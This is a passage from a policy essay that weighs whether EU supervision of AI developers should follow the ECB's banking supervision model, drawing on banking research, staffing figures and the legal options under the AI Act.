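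The clearest evidence that supervision prevents failures comes from the 1980s, when a regional supervisor of American savings institutions had to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. All but 11 of the supervision staff quit, and only two of those who stayed were field examiners, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), they used this disruption as a natural experiment.

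The region's savings institutions then took much more risk than others under the same rules, and more of them failed. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the extra risk-taking stopped after the national authority sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks in 1986. This is evidence that supervision needs enough staff, wherever they are based. That is a concern for the AI Office, which has few people to evaluate models.

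### Can a stricter central supervisor end up knowing less?

The SSM makes decisions centrally but relies on many national staff. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models such an arrangement mathematically. In the model, local supervisors inspect banks and report what they find to a central supervisor, which decides whether to intervene. The local supervisors are more reluctant to intervene than the central one, perhaps because they would lose a national champion or be blamed for missing the problem.

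Inspecting takes effort. The more a local supervisor makes, the likelier it is to discover what a bank is really doing, but the cost rises with the square of the effort. If *V* is the value to the local supervisor of knowing everything and *e* is its chance of finding out, a simple version of its problem is to choose the *e* that maximises:

*e* × *V* − 50*e*²

The best choice is *e* = *V*/100. Suppose ten of a country's banks take serious risks and 13 take moderate ones. The local supervisor gains 6 points for each serious case it stops and would leave the banks taking moderate risks alone. The central supervisor wants to intervene in both groups.

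Its tougher standard also changes how banks behave. In this example, three of the moderate banks decide they can't meet it anyway and start taking serious risks. The other ten stay as they are.

| | Local supervisor decides | Centre decides, small disagreement | Centre decides, large disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from stopping serious risks | 10 × 6 = 60 | 13 × 6 = 78 | 13 × 6 = 78 |
| Loss from interventions the local supervisor dislikes | 0 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
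| Value of knowing everything | 60 | 68 | 38 |
| Chance of finding out | 60% | 68% | 38% |

When the disagreement is small, the local supervisor works harder than before, because there are more dangerous banks to catch. If it is large, the local supervisor would rather not find out about the moderately risky banks, since every discovery leads to an intervention it considers a mistake. But it can't avoid those discoveries without also missing some serious cases. In the full model, the banking system can then become riskier despite the tougher standard.

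Carletti and colleagues point out that the SSM has some protection against this. The ECB's power to take over smaller banks gives national supervisors a reason to do their work properly, and ECB staff lead the joint supervisory teams. Even so, the composition of the teams seems to matter. Haselmann and colleagues found that, after the SSM began, banks reported higher risk weights when fewer members of their supervisory team came from the bank's home country.

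The problem mostly doesn't arise when the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, because the office collects information directly rather than through national authorities. It could arise for AI systems like ChatGPT, where the office needs those authorities to report suspicions and lend inspectors. An authority that expected the office to treat a large local employer too harshly might choose not to investigate thoroughly.

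A similar problem could arise with the developers, which do most of the testing of their own models. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability may have to delay a profitable product, so a stricter AI Office gives it more reason to run tests that are unlikely to find anything. Developers also have their own reasons to look for dangers, such as avoiding a scandal. The AI Act requires them to test, but it is hard to prove that a developer didn't look hard enough. If the office becomes stricter, it will also need to do more of its own testing.

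### Do only a few developers matter?

The AI Act has already moved supervision of models to the EU level. An SSM-style AI supervisor would go further by being independent of the Commission, assigning a permanent team to each leading developer, and supervising the whole company. Whether this is a good idea depends first on how many companies there are to supervise.

Supervisory teams for AI developers look easier to staff than those for banks. The ECB needs teams for 112 banking groups, while a dozen teams would probably cover the developers of the most advanced models. At ten people per team, that would take 120 staff. According to Christoph, a report by Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

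A supervisor focused on large firms can push risky business towards small ones. In Germany, some risky lending moved to smaller banks, which may not be so bad, since a small bank is easier to close. A similar shift among AI developers would be more worrying, because if a model can help someone attack a power grid, the size of the company that made it matters little. Anyone can also modify a model whose weights are public without first becoming a large developer.

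A few supervisory teams could still cover most of the risk at any one time. But the list of developers would have to change much faster than the ECB's list of banks, and someone would have to monitor the companies not on it.

### Does the harm cross borders?

An AI model released in Paris is available in Tallinn the same day. Economic theory supports joint supervision of products that cross borders this easily, up to a point. The Systemic Risk Centre describes an economic model in which a supranational supervisor is most useful when one country's mistakes do a lot of harm in others and the countries are fairly alike. If they differ too much, a common policy may suit none of them.

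EU countries have similar reasons to fear an AI-assisted cyberattack, but some have more to lose from strict supervision than others. France has Mistral, while most of the others have no leading developer.

A stronger objection is that the EU's external border matters more here than the borders between its member states. The SSM brought the supervisors of a bank like Fortis into one system. A new supervisor in Brussels could not do the same for OpenAI, because its laboratories would still be in California.

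Euro-area governments also got the prospect of direct help from the joint rescue fund in return for giving up control of their banks. Nobody is offering governments a joint fund for AI disasters, so they have less reason to pay for another powerful supervisor. They could create such a fund, but agreeing on what it should cover would be hard.

### Are national authorities too lenient or too weak?

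The German loan data suggest that national supervisors can be lenient towards large firms for years. In data protection, a field closer to AI, Christoph notes that enforcement of the EU's privacy law has been slow because it is split between 27 national authorities, some of which have been criticised for inconsistent decisions and a lack of resources.

But the EU has already made the Commission, rather than national authorities, the supervisor of general-purpose models, so national authorities' leniency is not a reason to make the AI Office more like the SSM. The relevant question is whether the Commission is too lenient.

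The Commission's record on online platforms is mixed. The main duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph, who thinks they still made platforms take the law more seriously. The cases show that the Commission is willing to open proceedings against powerful companies, but they are weaker evidence that it would take a popular model off the market.

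Independence would help the AI Office resist political pressure, but it wouldn't give it more experts. An independent agency with as few evaluators as the Commission has would struggle just as much to keep up with developers. It might grow more easily if it could charge developers fees, as the ECB charges banks, but the Commission could ask legislators for the same power without giving up control of the office.

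### Can a supervisor measure the risk?

American bank supervisors score banks from 1 to 5, and Correia and colleagues found that the scores strongly predict which banks will fail within a year. The revised version of their study adds that decisions to close a bank usually rest on hard information about its capital. When a bank's capital is nearly gone, the supervisor doesn't have to settle what makes a bank dangerous.

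AI has no agreed measure comparable to a capital ratio. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and test results depend heavily on the testing method. Even with a perfect measure of ability, a supervisor wouldn't know how likely people are to misuse the model or how well its safeguards will hold up.

It is also hard to check whether a measure works for AI. Researchers can compare thousands of old bank ratings with later bank failures. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, and waiting to collect one would mean allowing the harm that supervision is meant to prevent.

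Bank supervisors' numbers are less objective than they look, however. Large and small German banks reported very different risk weights for the same borrower, and the supervisor accepted both. Supervisors also help produce the numbers. According to Correia and colleagues, corrections to a bank's accounts after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in its capital in the five years before it fails. Banking got a usable measure partly because supervisors kept challenging banks' valuations of their loans.

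AI supervisors could start a similar process without waiting for a perfect test. They could require all developers to run some of the same tests under the same conditions, check a sample of the results, and record where their own predictions turned out wrong. After several years, this might produce meaningful scores.

Until such a measure exists, the AI Office can't sensibly set a numerical safety requirement for each developer, the way the ECB sets a capital requirement for each bank. But a permanent supervisory team, another part of the SSM model, could still ask who can switch off a misbehaving agent or whether engineers have fixed last year's problem. A supervisor has more need of staff who know the company when it can learn less from standard reports.

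### Would a college for each developer work?

A supervisory college seems a natural way to supervise companies whose products are used in many countries. Each leading developer could have its own college, where authorities from the main countries concerned would meet regularly and warn each other about dangers.

The first difficulty with a supervisory college for AI developers is who would chair it. A bank's home supervisor chairs its college, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't have a home supervisor. If the US government wants to take part, the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department, which has already made Anthropic withdraw models.

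The AI Office could chair a college without US authorities, because it has stronger legal powers over models than most other possible members. All the members, including the AI Office, would then be host supervisors. They could compare what the developer had told each of them and spot any differences, but they might still not know about a danger that the developer had reported only to US authorities.

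Starting with Mistral would be easier, since the EU is its home supervisor. The AI Office could invite authorities from other countries where people use Mistral's models and show them what information a good home supervisor shares. This would mainly be practice, but would also give the EU something to offer when it asked other governments for the same treatment.

### What would the members share?

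The most useful information to share would probably be serious incidents, test results, planned evaluations and any measures a member was about to order. The members could also agree on a yearly programme, like the ones banking colleges draw up. If Britain tested a model's hacking abilities and the EU tested whether it could help with biological weapons, they would learn more than if both ran the same test.

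The members of a supervisory college wouldn't need to share the model's weights. Each government office that held a copy would be another place thieves could try to steal it. The members could leave the weights with the developer and exchange results, sharing the most dangerous details only with those who needed them.

Even that would require a lot of trust, since intelligence agencies would also be interested in some of the results. A college would need a firm rule that members could use what they learned only to reduce the danger, and some governments might not believe each other's promises to follow it.

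### Why would the home country join?

National supervisors of AI developers would seem to have weak incentives to protect people abroad. The Systemic Risk Centre reports that in the global financial crisis, national supervisors acted later when more of a bank's depositors and borrowers were abroad and more of its shareholders were at home. The supervisor's own country had more to gain from letting a weak bank carry on, and foreigners would bear more of the losses if it failed. American AI developers similarly create much of their profit and employment in the United States, while their models can do harm anywhere.

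Suppose the American authority learns that a model can help criminals attack European hospitals. If it warns the EU, the AI Office restricts the model and the developer loses €300 million in sales. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance of an attack that costs Europe €5 billion, an expected cost of €500 million. The warning would save an expected €200 million overall, but the United States would bear the loss and Europe would get the benefit.

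Cross-border supervision is easier for AI than for banking in one respect, because a host country can protect itself without reducing protection elsewhere. When host authorities ring-fence a failing bank's assets, creditors in other countries lose out. If the EU restricts a dangerous American model, the United States loses business, but its hospitals are no less safe.

That leaves some room for a bargain. The members could agree to give a developer two weeks to fix a problem before restricting its model, unless the danger was immediate. If this cut the expected loss of sales to €30 million, the United States might join in exchange for warnings about dangers that foreign authorities found first. Developers might also support the plan if a college spared them from answering ten slightly different sets of questions.

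The evidence from banking suggests that a college would achieve only modest results even if the United States joined. Cooperation worked best for smaller international banks, and the leading AI developers look more like the largest ones. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, studied 268 agreements and found that banks moved lending and risk to countries the agreements didn't cover. This distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average. An AI developer could similarly test or release risky models first in countries outside its college. A college would also do little about Chinese developers unless China wanted one.

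### What have others proposed?

*AI Meets Financial Regulation* (Passador and Bravi, 2025) proposes closer cooperation between the AI Office and the ECB on AI in finance, such as credit scoring and trading systems, where the two bodies' interests already overlap. This would help when a bank's model goes wrong, but it is a much narrower idea than supervising AI developers the way the ECB supervises banks.

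Pour Demain's staffing target addresses the AI Office's most obvious weakness without changing its legal status. Christoph also proposes a change within the existing system, suggesting that the office use its dialogues with developers to obtain binding commitments early on, a method familiar to the Commission from competition law. He warns that if the commitments are vague, developers will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them.

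The AI Office is now collecting proposals for embedded evaluators. These come closer to the banking models because they would place outsiders inside the companies, but they leave open who in the AI Office would read the evaluators' reports every month and keep track of what the previous ones said.

### What could the EU do under present law?

The Commission could create a named team for each leading developer now, without a vote in Parliament, because the AI Act leaves the organisation of the office to the Commission. The teams could copy the more sensible SSM rules by having a leader who changes every few years and doesn't come from the developer's home country, so the team for Mistral wouldn't have a French leader.

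A team would also need regular work between crises. It could send each developer a regular set of questions, follow up on the previous year's answers and give the developer an internal score. The score would have no legal effect, but officials would have to record their view of the developer before something went wrong. The Commission has already said that companies outside the code of practice can expect more requests for information, as Christoph notes, so the team supervising Meta might have more work than the one supervising OpenAI.

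National experts could also join, working on AI systems under the 2026 amendments if their authorities agreed, and on models as temporary Commission staff. The Commission could also negotiate confidentiality arrangements with Britain and other countries under Article 78. Several such arrangements, together with regular meetings, would amount to a modest supervisory college.

The Commission's power to make developers' promises binding might produce something like an inspection. During a dialogue about a systemic risk, a developer could offer to admit independent evaluators to its laboratory, and the Commission could turn the offer into a legal obligation. Lawyers might argue over whether access for evaluators counts as a way to address a risk. The developer would also have to offer first, but it might be willing to if it faced losing the European market.

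### What would need a new law or a treaty?

| Reform | What it would take |
|---|---|
| A duty to explain why the AI Office closed an alert from the scientific panel | A change to the Commission's own implementing rules; the office could also do it voluntarily |
| A legal requirement to have a permanent team for each leading developer | An amendment to the AI Act |
| Inspections of premises in the EU in cases about models | An amendment to the AI Act |
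| Supervision of a developer's managers, internal controls and unreleased models | An amendment to the AI Act, and a much larger AI Office |
| An independent AI agency with limited discretion | A new EU regulation |
| An independent AI supervisor with discretion as wide as the ECB's | Probably a change to the EU treaties |
| Inspections in California | The consent of the United States |
| A college that can make binding decisions about an American developer | An international agreement, and probably a new American law |

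The right to inspect premises would be the most useful amendment relative to the size of the legal change. The 2026 rules on AI systems already contain the text, so legislators would only have to extend it to models. A power to judge whether a developer's managers are fit for their jobs would be much harder to write, since there is no agreement on what an AI executive needs to know.

The ECB couldn't supervise AI developers under the current treaties, because Article 127(6), the legal basis for the SSM, covers only banks and certain other financial institutions. The *Meroni* doctrine would also prevent the EU from giving a new agency the ECB's broad discretion. All 27 member states would have to ratify a treaty change, and it is hard to imagine them doing so for AI supervision alone.

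Legislators could avoid much of this by splitting the work. An independent agency would evaluate models and publish its recommendations, while the Commission kept the power to restrict or withdraw the models. The EU already does something similar with medicines, where an agency's experts assess a drug and the Commission decides whether to authorise it. The Commission could still overrule the agency to protect a trade deal, but it would have to do so despite a published opinion that the model was dangerous.
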